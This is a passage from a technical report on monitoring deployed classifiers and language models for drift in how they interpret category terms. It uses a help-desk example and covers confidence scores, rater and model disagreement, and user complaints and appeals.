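The construction establishes that a monitor that raises no alarm guarantees only that the quantity it tracks has not changed. A monitor that tracked x alone would have raised an alarm at once, but a false one for anyone who cares about the predictions. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several scores. Adding one that measures distance from the old center catches this shift, though the combination may still miss others.

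### Does the model's confidence give a warning?

An unchanged model's confidence cannot respond to a change in what users mean by a term, but it might reduce the number of new labels needed. If the model were less confident on exactly the cases where it lacked information about how users interpret the term, the company could ask people to label only those.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested something close to this. Contracts, manuals and online communities often give a familiar word a special meaning and state it only once. One distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit, and a separate clause obliges the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor has to report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered incorrectly when it saw only the reporting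 clause and correctly once it also had the definition. Nothing in the clause indicates that the word is narrower than usual. A new customer group's sense of "urgent" presents much the same problem, since nobody has put it in the prompt.

Wu and Xiao wrote multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on such local definitions, and gave them to language models with and without the definitions. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two versions of DeepSeek's Flash model. The most controlled questions used an artificial vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. It included common words with new meanings, invented words, and common words with their usual meanings.

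The next table gives the error rates without definitions on 456 of these questions. Its last two columns give AUROC, the same measure as ROC AUC above, for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Here it is the chance that a random wrong answer shows more doubt than a random right one, and 0.5 again means guessing. Wu and Xiao measured doubt in two ways, by how much ten repeated answers differed and by the model's stated confidence.

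| Kind of word | Errors, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Errors, GPT-6 Astra | AUROC, repeated answers | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, redefined | 44% | 37% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 25% | 13% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Common word, usual meaning | 15% | 4% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Both models did worst on redefined common words, where DeepSeek's uncertainty was also least useful for predicting its errors. The 95% intervals for 0.56 and 0.46 both include 0.5. On invented words, its uncertainty was a modest guide to its errors. Models seem to become somewhat less certain when they meet an unknown word, but not when a familiar word is used in an unfamiliar sense. This is a problem for operators because category terms such as "urgent" and "toxic" are familiar words, so monitoring for rare or new vocabulary would miss changes in how a model interprets them.

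Asking the model the same question again didn't help much. On a larger set of 761 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash first gave 229 wrong answers. Wu and Xiao then drew ten more answers to each question at a standard randomness setting. For 93 of the 229 errors (41%), all ten repeated the same wrong answer. A majority vote among the ten would have left 62% of the errors in place, and 65% of those on redefined common words.

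They also tried Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score with each answer. Without definitions, Jev's confidence separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of about 0.64 on both the artificial vocabulary and real contracts. When Jev had a short explanation of the term, written from the source, the figures rose to 0.82 and 0.87. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that confidence is much better at flagging cases where a known definition is hard to apply than cases where the definition is missing.

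Checking one model against another can leave many errors undetected. On the artificial vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash was also wrong on 78% of the items that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. An operator who compares models, as some disagreement monitors do, would find them agreeing on many wrong answers.

### Why the model cannot supply the missing definition

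If the model lacks the users' definition, an operator might ask it to work one out. The help desk could prompt its model to describe what a payroll office would probably mean by "urgent" and then apply that description. Wu and Xiao tested this approach too, on the 761 questions about the artificial vocabulary.

| What DeepSeek V4 Flash received | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
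| No definition | 70% | | |
| The source's own definition | 97% | 209 | 6 |
| An explanation from its own knowledge | 71% | 86 | 79 |

The model's own explanation spoiled almost as many answers as it fixed. Accuracy reached 95% with an explanation that a model wrote after reading the source, so the difficulty was a lack of information found only in the source, rather than an inability to write a good explanation. Because some definitions might have helped merely by sharing words with the correct option, Wu and Xiao looked separately at 180 questions where a check found no such overlap. On those questions, the source's definition raised accuracy from 62% to 91%, and the model's own explanation lowered it to 54%.

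Errors on real contracts were harder to fix. Wu and Xiao gave GPT-5.6 Terra 1,500 questions about them, deliberately including many difficult ones. Adding the extracted definitions raised accuracy only from 79% to 84%, correcting 163 of 320 errors but making 83 right answers wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and the answer to one question depended on a redacted exhibit. On a separate set of 671 questions written around the definitions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%.

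A further experiment by Wu and Xiao shows how much a label adds. They had a small open model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, read the questions without definitions. On redefined common words, the small model's uncertainty predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.54. The AUROC was 0.80 when they used the answer key to score each question by the probability the small model gave the correct option. That score can help reviewers choose which labeled questions to check first, but it can't be computed for live tickets because they have no answer key.

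These experiments are limited because language models drafted most of the questions and their answer keys. Two other models checked 20 keys from each collection against the sources. Both found support for 18 keys from the artificial vocabulary and 13 from the contracts, but only 3 from a collection based on Reddit communities. One author reviewed 27 questions, mostly ones on which the checking models had disagreed, and judged 14 invalid or unsupported by the source. Removing those 14 barely changed the results, but most keys remain unreviewed.

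The questions were also multiple choice and designed to expose the problem, so we can't infer from them how often it arises in live traffic. On two public contract tasks, adding definitions changed the scores by about a point at most. Wu and Xiao did not let the models ask for clarification or search the source. Their results come from one point in time, so they apply to drift only to the extent that new users are like a document whose definition the model hasn't seen.

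### Changed inputs as a reason to collect labels

Label-free monitoring is more useful for deciding when to collect labels than for replacing them. For example, a monitor can detect when payroll clerks mention tax tables and paydays long before anyone knows whether the clerks interpret "urgent" differently.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how much prompts vary between groups of real users. They took 479,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024, and divided the prompts by time, location and user type. User type combined how early people began using the service with how heavily they used it.

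They then trained pairs of models that differed only in their training prompts. The "home" model in each pair learned from prompts from the same group or period as the test prompts, while the "outsider" learned from a different group's prompts or from earlier ones. GPT-4o served as an LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs) and picked the better answer. The table also reports MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1.

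| What separated the prompts | Similarity (MAUVE) | Outsider lost | Outsider won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | | |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

All three kinds of change are clearly distinguishable from random variation, as a trigger requires. But the size of the change predicts the damage poorly. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the outsider lost about twice as often when the type of user changed. An alarm that went off only below a similarity of 0.55 would have caught the average change over time but missed the average change of users.

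The study design explains part of this contrast, because both models in the comparisons over time could learn from the same early months, which made them more alike and their contests closer. Within those comparisons, larger shifts did tend to go with more losses. The choice of measure also matters. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was no higher for prompts from a different type of user than for random samples, so a monitor based on it would have missed the change of users.

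Seegmiller and Preum tested how well models follow instructions in general, not how they apply a category term, and they used an LLM judge to reach their verdicts. For the help desk, the results support checking a new customer group even when its tickets look only moderately different, but they don't show how large the interpretation gap will be.

### False alarms and misses

Sethi and Kantardzic built the two-stage procedure that this suggests. A monitor that needs no labels runs all the time, and an alarm triggers a request for a batch of labels. If accuracy on that batch has dropped significantly, the system retrains. Otherwise, it dismisses the alarm. Their monitor keeps a running average of the share of cases in the margin, the region close to the classifier's boundary where it is least certain. It raises an alarm when this average moves more than a chosen number of standard deviations,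 usually two, from its value on the training data.

They compared this with a monitor of the inputs alone, which measures how far the distribution of each feature has moved on a scale from 0 to 1. In an artificial example with two features, they shifted the data in several ways and recorded what happened to a linear classifier:

| Shift | Change in the inputs | Change in share near the boundary | Change in error rate |
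|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the boundary | 0.58 | −4 points | None |
| Toward the boundary | 0.58 | +42 points | +5 points |
| All features at once | 0.69 | −5 points | +50 points |

The input monitor gives the same reading for the first two shifts, although only one is harmful, so an alarm on the harmless one would waste a batch of human labels. The margin monitor distinguishes those two but barely reacts to the last shift, which makes half of the classifier's labels wrong, because the cases have moved to where the classifier is confident but mistaken. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drastic shifts rare in practice. They may be less rare for category terms, given how often Wu and Xiao's models repeated the same wrong answer about a familiar word.

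On four real data streams of spam, phishing pages and network attacks, the input monitor raised 12 alarms, 7 of them false, and the margin monitor raised 6, 2 of them false. The margin monitor needed labels for between 5% and 19% of each stream, and its accuracy was on average within about a percentage point of that of a system that checked every label. These conditions are favorable because attackers change what they send. Sethi and Kantardzic describe the margin monitor as tracking P(Y|X) indirectly, but this works only when a change in the correct labels comes with a change in the cases near the boundary.

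Statistical significance is not a good filter for false alarms, because with enough cases a test will detect differences too small to affect anyone. Solozobov cites a report by Eck and colleagues (2022) on deployed supply-chain models, in which every test for changed inputs was highly significant but none of the changes mattered for operations.

The help desk can weigh false alarms against missed drift. Suppose each false alarm leads staff to label 100 tickets unnecessarily. If the payroll offices send 1,000 tickets a month and nobody notices that the gap for them is 30% rather than 6%, the system mislabels 240 more tickets a month than it would for the established users. On these numbers, a sensitive trigger is worth several false alarms. But Sethi and Kantardzic warn that experts who keep finding nothing may begin to disregard the alarms, so there is a limit to how many false ones the help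 desk should accept.

The most useful input to monitor may be the customer's industry rather than the text of the ticket, but a standard threshold can still be too slow. If payroll offices sent 2% of tickets at the start and now send 10%, the PSI for their share is 0.08 × ln(0.10/0.02) − 0.08 × ln(0.90/0.98) ≈ 0.14. Solozobov's threshold for the loans was 0.25, which the payroll offices would not reach until they sent about 14% of all tickets. The company can avoid this delay by labeling 100 tickets from any new industry as soon as that industry has sent that many. If the check finds no problem, the company can make the current mix of customers the new baseline, so that the alarm doesn't stay on for years as it did with the loans.

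No trigger of this kind will fire if the technology firms change their minds but keep sending the same tickets. For this reason, Solozobov recommends periodic audits with labels, and the company would have to run them even in months when every chart is flat.

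## What does disagreement between raters, groups and models reveal?

When the help desk does pay for labels, it must decide how many people should label each ticket. Suppose one payroll clerk labels each ticket and the system differs from her on 40% of them. Clerks in general may read "urgent" differently from the system, or the tickets may be so borderline that clerks would differ as much from each other. With only one label per ticket, the company can't tell which explanation is right. In disagreement monitoring, several people label the same tickets so that it can.

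### Comparing labels within and between groups

The company samples recent tickets and asks several members of each group, say five payroll clerks and five people from technology firms, to label every ticket independently. It then calculates how often labels differ between two members of the same group, between members of different groups, and between the system and a member of each group.

The disagreement rate within a group is the baseline for judging the other rates. If a share q of the group gives the more common label on a ticket, two random members differ with probability 2q(1 − q). A system that gives the more common label differs from a random member with probability 1 − q, which is the lowest rate any system can achieve.

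| Share giving the more common label | Two members differ | Best possible system differs from a member |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 10% |
| 60% | 48% | 40% |

If 90% of clerks agree on each ticket, a system that differs from 40% of their labels must contradict the majority on three tickets in eight (5/8 × 0.10 + 3/8 × 0.90 = 0.40), so it interprets the category differently. If the clerks split 60 to 40 on each ticket, even the best possible system would differ from 40% of their labels, and one that differs from 45% is only five points worse. That system also agrees with the clerks more often than they agree with each other, so the 45% mostly reflects how vague the tickets are.

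The same logic applies to two groups. Let q_A and q_B be the shares of groups A and B that call a ticket urgent. A member of A and a member of B differ with a probability of q_A(1 − q_B) + q_B(1 − q_A). Subtracting the average of the two within-group rates leaves a simple remainder:

between-group rate − average within-group rate = (q_A − q_B)²

The remainder for a sample is the average of this square over its tickets. It is zero if both groups split the same way on every ticket, however vague the tickets are, and it grows only when the groups' answers diverge.

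Suppose 90% of each group agree on the label for every ticket, but the two majorities choose opposite labels for 30% of tickets. The system always follows the majority of technology users.

| Who labels the ticket | Share of tickets on which they differ |
|---|---|
| Two technology users | 18% |
| Two payroll clerks | 18% |
| A technology user and a payroll clerk | 37% |
| The system and a technology user | 10% |
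| The system and a payroll clerk | 34% |

The clerks are as consistent as the technology users, so vagueness cannot explain the last row. The system disagrees with a clerk 37.2% of the time, while two clerks disagree 18% of the time. The 19.2-point difference matches 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.192.

Small panels can distort the comparison with the best possible system. If clerks split 60 to 40 and five of them label each ticket, the smaller side of the panel averages only about 30%, because chance makes some panels look more united than the whole group is. A company that took 30% as the lowest possible disagreement rate would wrongly fault a system that always chose the whole group's majority label, since that system would still disagree with 40% of clerks. The rate at which two panel members differ doesn't have this bias, so it is a safer benchmark. It is also lenient, because a system can stay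 below it while its reading differs somewhat from the group's.

### How much do groups of raters differ?

Much of the evidence on rater groups comes from one survey, reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). In it, 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people per comment. Raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. With other factors held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+. The 85% probably overstates disagreement in ordinary traffic, because Kumar and colleagues oversampled the kinds of comment that had divided raters in a pilot.

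Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, reanalyzed this survey, so their results are not independent of it. They compared whether 16,221 of the raters thought the same comments should be removed. After adjusting for age, education and politics, they estimated that Asian raters would remove 39% of comments, Black raters 35%, Hispanic raters 33%, and White raters less than any of these groups. The figures were 33% for women and 30% for men, and 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual raters and 31% for others.

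Women and Asian raters asked for more removals without rating the comments as more toxic. Two groups can therefore give similar answers, on average, about whether comments are "toxic" but differ on whether they "should be removed", so an operator has to ask raters the exact question that the system answers.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation. In each of 2,000 runs, they drew a team of 20 raters. For each comment that at least one team member had rated, they used one such member's recorded answer to decide whether to keep it. They measured how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. With few LGB people on the team, the reduction was about 10% for LGB users and 18% for others.

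That last difference is surprising because the two groups would remove almost the same share of comments. The likely explanation is that they would remove different comments, and these differences cancel out in the total, as they did in the help desk's flag rate. Some of the effect may also come from individuals. Each comment has only about five ratings, so the only LGB rating of a removed comment may come from the person who removed it. If that rating counts toward the group's score, adding LGB moderators will appear to help LGB users even if LGB people have little in common. But the pattern persisted when Chen and Lee used a model to fill in missing decisions and let panels of up to 20 people vote, which should reduce this overlap. With panels of five, LGB users remained less protected than others until about 70% of the moderators were LGB.

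A study of political groups came closer to the design described above. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues collected labels for 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos, aiming for 20 raters per comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. When they compared the groups' majority answers on what was offensive, the closest pair, Democrats and Independents, reached a kappa of only 0.43. This doesn't by itself prove that the groups have different readings, because vague comments also lower the kappa. If a comment divides every group in half, chance largely determines which way a small panel's majority falls.

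### Why the groups must label the same cases

For *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), nine people labeled 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not. Three native speakers of Saudi Arabic labeled only the Saudi comments, and three speakers each of Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic labeled only theirs.

| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 2,257 | 2,149 | 2,325 |
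| Sexist according to the majority | 42.7% | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| All three raters agree | 62.2% | 70.5% | 65.2% |
| Share each rater called sexist (range) | 37–49% | 32–36% | 33–55% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Raters agreed moderately within each dialect, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labelers. Across all three dialects, the raters split on 34.1% of comments. When three raters split, two of the three pairs differ, so a random pair differed on about 23% of comments.

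Carelessness explains little of this disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga repeated 96 earlier comments in later sessions, and raters gave the same label as before 93.4% of the time. They therefore disagreed with themselves on about 7% of comments, compared with 23% for disagreement between raters. They also labeled comments with an obvious answer correctly 98% of the time on average. The three Moroccan raters used the same guidelines, yet one labeled a third of the comments sexist and another more than half. They seem to have set different thresholds for sexism.

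The table cannot show whether Moroccans and Egyptians read "sexist" differently. The Moroccan comments may have contained more sexism, and with only three raters per dialect, one unusual rater can shift the result for a whole country. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest collecting further labels on the same comments to make that comparison. The help desk has the same problem if payroll clerks label only payroll tickets. It can still compare the system with the clerks, but it can't compare the clerks with the technology users unless both groups label some of the same tickets.

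### Disputes inside moderation teams

Some organizations already have repeated judgments of the same cases in their records. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied the public moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities, which contain 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content over five years. It counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators took conflicting actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions, and nearly half of those actions were in cases involving a bot.

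The disputes with bots show where a system's judgments differ from those of the group it serves. In 93% of the disputes where a bot acted first and a human last, a human approval directly followed a bot removal. Many of these bots match keywords. One removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". Such reversals give an operator examples of the system's misreadings without extra work, but only for cases that a human happened to review.

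Human moderators disagree about some rules more than others. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only about 5% of undisputed ones, while rules about format, such as a minimum comment length, seldom caused disputes. In 11,587 pairs of conflicting human decisions, the moderator who overruled the other had, on average, 51 more days of experience. The final label in a log may therefore reflect experienced moderators' interpretation more than the team's.

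Logs probably understate disagreement, because a case that only one moderator handled counts as undisputed. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier audit of a Reddit community in which moderators independently reviewed old comments. When two of them reviewed the same comment, they disagreed 23% of the time. The Reddit logs are also old, ending in November 2022, and unrepresentative, because most of the communities that agreed to publish them discuss politics or other controversial subjects.

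### Disagreement between models as a cheap signal

Asking five people about every ticket costs five times as much as asking one, while a second model can label every ticket for very little. A noise audit measures how much verdicts vary among decision-makers that should be interchangeable, without needing correct answers. Weerasooriya and colleagues ran one on nine classifiers of offensive language. Eight were versions of BERT, an older language model, each trained on a different public dataset, and the ninth was Detoxify.

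The nine classifiers labeled three million YouTube comments, a million each from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Fleiss' kappa was 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22 respectively. Almost half of the comments got no flags, 0.03% got flags from all nine classifiers, and 17.5% got a flag from exactly one. Whether a website flagged a comment in that last group would depend on which classifier it had installed. Because eight of the classifiers shared a design, most of the variation among them probably came from their training data, including what each dataset's creators had counted as offensive.

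Models also differ by chance. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting values and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as the published model, and did the same with 16 versions of another classifier.

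| | 35 versions of one classifier | 16 versions of another |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on which at least two versions conflict | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Posts on which a random pair conflicts | 8.3% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues summarize the upper row by saying that the seed can change the decision on about 30% of posts. That figure depends on how many versions they compared, since adding a version can raise it but not lower it. An operator who replaces one version with another should expect a change closer to the lower row, which is also a useful baseline. If a retrained filter differs from its predecessor on 7% of cases, the seed alone could be responsible, whereas a difference of 20% would suggest that its interpretation of the category has changed. The test posts came from datasets designed to be difficult, so the baseline for ordinary traffic is probably lower. An operator can measure it by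 retraining the current filter a few times.

Conflicts between models are an unreliable sign of vagueness. Gomez and colleagues found more of them on posts that had divided human raters, but also many on posts where the raters were unanimous. When models disagree, it is therefore best to ask people, whose answers show whether the case is borderline or one of the models is wrong.

Comparing newer models can reveal errors that don't show in their scores. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with AraBERT, a smaller model that they trained on their raters' labels. The models had similar macro-F1 scores, 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.77 for AraBERT, but made different errors. Macro-F1 averages a measure of precision and recall over the two labels, so the rarer label counts equally. Even with the raters' definition of sexism in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged as sexist too many comments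 that merely concerned gender, such as religious advice on modest dress. AraBERT and a similar trained model more often missed sexism that was implicit or took the form of rules for how women should behave. A reviewer who read the comments on which the two kinds of model disagreed would find both problems.

Alipour and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-5 Mini, on 24,000 of the Reddit cases. Each model received the community's description and rules and had to predict the moderators' final decision. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on cases that humans had handled without dispute and 0.51 on disputes between humans. Because half of the cases of each kind ended in removal, guessing would score about 0.5. If the moderators were divided, the final decision might have gone the other way with a different person on duty, so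 the lower score is weak evidence about the model's reading, just as 45% disagreement is weak evidence about a group that splits 60 to 40.

### Models that agree on a misreading

When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but when they agree, both may be. With only two possible labels, the relationship is exact:

G₁ + G₂ = d + 2c

Here G₁ and G₂ are the two models' interpretation gaps, d is the share of cases on which the models differ, and c is the share on which both are wrong. Suppose the help desk's system is wrong on 30% of payroll tickets, a second model is wrong on 28%, and both are wrong on 26%. The models then differ on only 30 + 28 − 2 × 26 = 6% of tickets. An operator who tracked only d would see close agreement and miss the 26% of tickets that both models get wrong.

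Models can easily make the same errors when they learn from similar text and work from the same written policy. Wu and Xiao found this overlap when definitions were missing, and all the language models that Yue and Vance tested over-flagged comments containing "you". In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, the four Arabic-centered language models and GPT-5.6 Terra all flagged too many comments as sexist. Comparing any two of these five models would have missed much of the problem that the comparison with AraBERT revealed. A second model is more informative if it learned the term from a different source, ideally from labels by the population in question.

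People can also agree on a misreading. Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked their raters to guess what supporters of the other parties would find offensive. Democrats and Independents agreed more about what would offend Republicans than any other pair did about a third group, yet both were poor at predicting what Republicans actually found offensive. A moderation team of Democrats and Independents would look reliable if judged by its internal agreement, but it would still misjudge Republicans. Similarly, the help desk can't replace the payroll clerks with support staff who try to answer as clerks would, even if the staff all give the same answers.

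### Are demographic groups the right groups?

All these comparisons depend on how the operator defines the groups. The evidence largely supports the criticism that members of a demographic group, such as women, Egyptians or Republicans, don't share one reading of a word. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the cutoff of an existing toxicity classifier to suit different raters, choosing a cutoff for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while choosing one for each person improved it by 86%.

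Gordon and colleagues found something similar when they built the *Jury Learning* model, again using the survey by Kumar and colleagues. The model predicts how a particular person would rate a comment on a scale from 0 to 4.

| What the model knows besides the comment | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the rater | 0.90 |
| The rater's demographic and other group traits | 0.81 |
| Those traits and which individual is rating | 0.61 |

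Group traits account for less than a third of the total improvement, although they include politics and the importance of religion as well as gender, race, age and education. Two people who match on all of these can still rate comments quite differently.

A trait that predicts individuals poorly can still matter for monitoring, because the operator needs to know which users the errors affect. Without information about the raters, the model had an average error of 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. An operator who dropped the demographic breakdown because it explains little about individuals would miss that difference. When the model was given information about who was rating, the errors fell to 0.62 and 0.65.

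Operators can also group raters by the labels they give. Bazaid and Zubiaga mention earlier work that trained separate models for groups of annotators whose judgments were polarized in similar ways. At the help desk, analysts could ask 40 users from various companies to label the same 60 tickets, then group the users who give similar labels. One group might mark outages as urgent, while another marks anything close to a deadline. Some accountants at technology firms might fall in the same group as the payroll clerks, which a breakdown by industry would not show.

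This approach requires raters to have enough cases in common. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, most people rated about 20 of more than 100,000 comments, so two people chosen at random would rarely have rated the same one. Gordon and colleagues worked around such gaps with techniques from film recommendation systems, which predict a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. An operator who can choose the tickets can simply give everyone the same set.

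An analyst searching for groups can also find ones that don't exist. If ten clerks split 6 to 4 on one ticket and the analyst groups them by their answers, each group will agree internally and disagree completely with the other, even if every clerk answered at random. To guard against this, the analyst can form the groups using half of the tickets and compare them on the other half. If the groups reflect only chance, the remainder (q_A − q_B)² will be close to zero on the second half, apart from a little sampling noise. If it stays large, the groups have different readings, and the analyst can look for something the members share, such as their industry or job.

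### Predicting which cases will divide people

Because panels are expensive, some researchers train models to predict where people will disagree. With the *Jury Learning* software, a developer chooses the makeup of a jury. The software then selects matching raters from the data, predicts each one's answer and combines the predictions into a verdict. Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose juries for a hypothetical platform. The moderators' juries were far more varied than the original group of raters, and they changed 14% of the decisions a standard classifier would have made.

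An operator can also use such predictions to decide which cases to ask people to label. If the model predicts that most payroll clerks would call a ticket urgent and most technology users would not, labels from both groups on that ticket will be especially informative. A sample chosen this way helps show what the groups disagree about, but it exaggerates how often they disagree, so estimating the interpretation gap still requires a random sample.

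*Venire*, Koshy and colleagues' system, applies the idea to Reddit moderation. It uses a team's past decisions to predict how each moderator would rule on a new comment. From these predictions it computes the chance that two random moderators would disagree, which is the within-group rate 2q(1 − q). It then recommends that several moderators vote on the comments most likely to divide them.

Koshy and colleagues tested the predictions on a real rule by hiring 34 crowd workers to apply a Reddit community's ban on rudeness and hostility. The model and the workers each predicted with about 62% accuracy whether workers would be largely united or split on a comment. That is barely better than always predicting unity, which would have been right about 61% of the time, since the published precision and recall imply that workers split on about 39% of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga likewise found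 that their models could not reliably identify the comments that divided raters.

In simulations on the survey data from Kumar and colleagues, one rater first decided on each comment, and a selection rule then chose which comments to send to a panel for more opinions. The goal was for the final decision to match the majority of all five raters. Selecting the comments with the highest predicted disagreement barely helped, because when a comment splits people almost evenly, a further opinion is about as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. Selecting comments on which the first decision contradicted the predicted consensus worked much better. Sending about a third of the comments to panels this way produced nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. On the smaller set with the real Reddit rule, this required sending about 60%.

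The help desk could apply the same rule by first sending people the tickets where its system disagrees with the label most payroll clerks are predicted to choose, and then those where the clerks are likely to disagree with each other. But the predictions would be based on the clerks' past labels, so they would miss any later change in how clerks use "urgent".

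## What do users' complaints, corrections and appeals reveal?

Payroll clerks also react to the system's labels as they work, by pressing a thumbs-down button, complaining, rewording a ticket or canceling the contract. Unlike the output of the label-free monitors, these reactions can change when the clerks' interpretation of a category changes. But clerks choose when to react, and they also react to things other than wrong labels.

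| Signal | What it records | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether a user liked a result | Expectations, tone, speed |
| Complaint | An error that a user noticed and bothered to report | How easy complaining is, and whether it helps |
| Edit or override | A label that somebody rejected and changed | Who has the power to change labels |
| Rephrased request | A first answer that did not satisfy the user | Afterthoughts, an unclear first message |
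| Appeal and reversal | A contested decision that a reviewer changed | The reviewer's own reading |
| Leaving the service | A lost customer | Price, competitors, a need that ended |

Overrides are easy to misinterpret. When support staff move a ticket to the urgent queue, they apply their own reading of "urgent", which may be closer to the technology firms' reading than to the clerks'.

### Three complaints from each group

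Suppose the technology firms report 5% of the system's errors and the payroll clerks report 1%. Most of the clerks don't know that a label decides their place in the queue.

| | Established users | Payroll offices |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 60 | 300 |
| Share of errors reported | 5% | 1% |
| Complaints | 3 | 3 |

The system is wrong five times as often for the clerks, but a manager who compared the complaints would think it serves both groups equally well.

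To produce a complaint, the system has to make an error and the user has to report it. If G is the interpretation gap and r is the reporting rate, the share of errors that users report, then complaints per case are:

c = G × r

For two groups A and B, it follows that:

G_A / G_B = (c_A / c_B) × (r_B / r_A)

Here the complaint rates are equal, so the ratio of the gaps is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. The manager can't calculate this ratio without the reporting rates. The manager also needs them to track the gap for one group over time. Its complaints may double because the gap has doubled or because the company has added a "report" button.

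Some users also complain about labels they would accept on reflection. If 0.1% of correct labels draw a complaint, the expected number of complaints rises to 3.7 for the clerks and 3.94 for the technology firms, so the better-served group complains more.

Reporting rates also differ by type of error. A clerk whose urgent ticket sits in the ordinary queue will notice, but one who gets a quick answer to a trivial question has no reason to complain. If clerks report 2% of the 150 missed tickets and none of the 150 false alarms, the company still receives three complaints, all about misses. It might conclude that the system is too strict and lower the cutoff, which would add false alarms that nobody reports.

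### Asking about decisions nobody contested

The company can estimate the reporting rate by asking users about decisions they let stand. It picks 100 of the clerks' 997 uncontested tickets at random and asks the sender of each whether it should have been marked urgent. Since 297 of the 997 labels are wrong, about 30 of the 100 answers will contradict the system. With n cases, k valid complaints and a share u of sampled answers that contradict the label, the estimates are:

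errors = k + u × (n − k)

reporting rate = k / errors

For the clerks, this gives 3 + 0.30 × 997 ≈ 302 errors and a reporting rate of 1%. For the technology firms, about 6 of 100 answers would contradict the label, giving 63 errors and a reporting rate of 4.8%.

The margin of error is again about 9 points, so the clerks could have made anywhere from about 210 to 390 errors. The number of complaints also varies by chance. A group that files three a month on average will file one or none in about a fifth of months, so it is better to pool several months.

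The survey provides nearly all of the information about the size of the gap. Once the company knows the reporting rate, it can use complaints to track the gap until the next survey, as long as the rate stays the same. If the technology firms' complaints rise from 3 to 6 per 1,000 tickets, either their gap has grown to 12% or they have started to report 10% of errors, and a second small survey can show which.

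The survey should ask about the label, not satisfaction, and be sent soon after the ticket, before the outcome influences the answer. The main risk is non-response, because the people who answer may resemble those who complain. Paid raters who label random tickets, as in periodic re-annotation, avoid that problem but may interpret the tickets differently from the people who sent them.

### What reversal rates measure

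Online platforms publish a lot of data on appeals because the Digital Services Act, a European Union law, gives users the right to contest moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own rules rather than the law, so most of these disputes probably concerned category terms that the companies defined themselves. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints.

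The reversal rate among appealed decisions can differ from the error rate among all decisions, because users choose what to appeal. Suppose reviewers always rule correctly and reverse 30% of the decisions appealed. If users are equally likely to appeal right and wrong decisions, the error rate is also 30%. If they are ten times as likely to appeal a wrong decision, it is about 4%, and if they are a hundred times as likely, it is about 0.4%. At the help desk, all three complaints from each group might be justified, and the reversal rate would then be 100% for both groups despite gaps of 30% and 6%.

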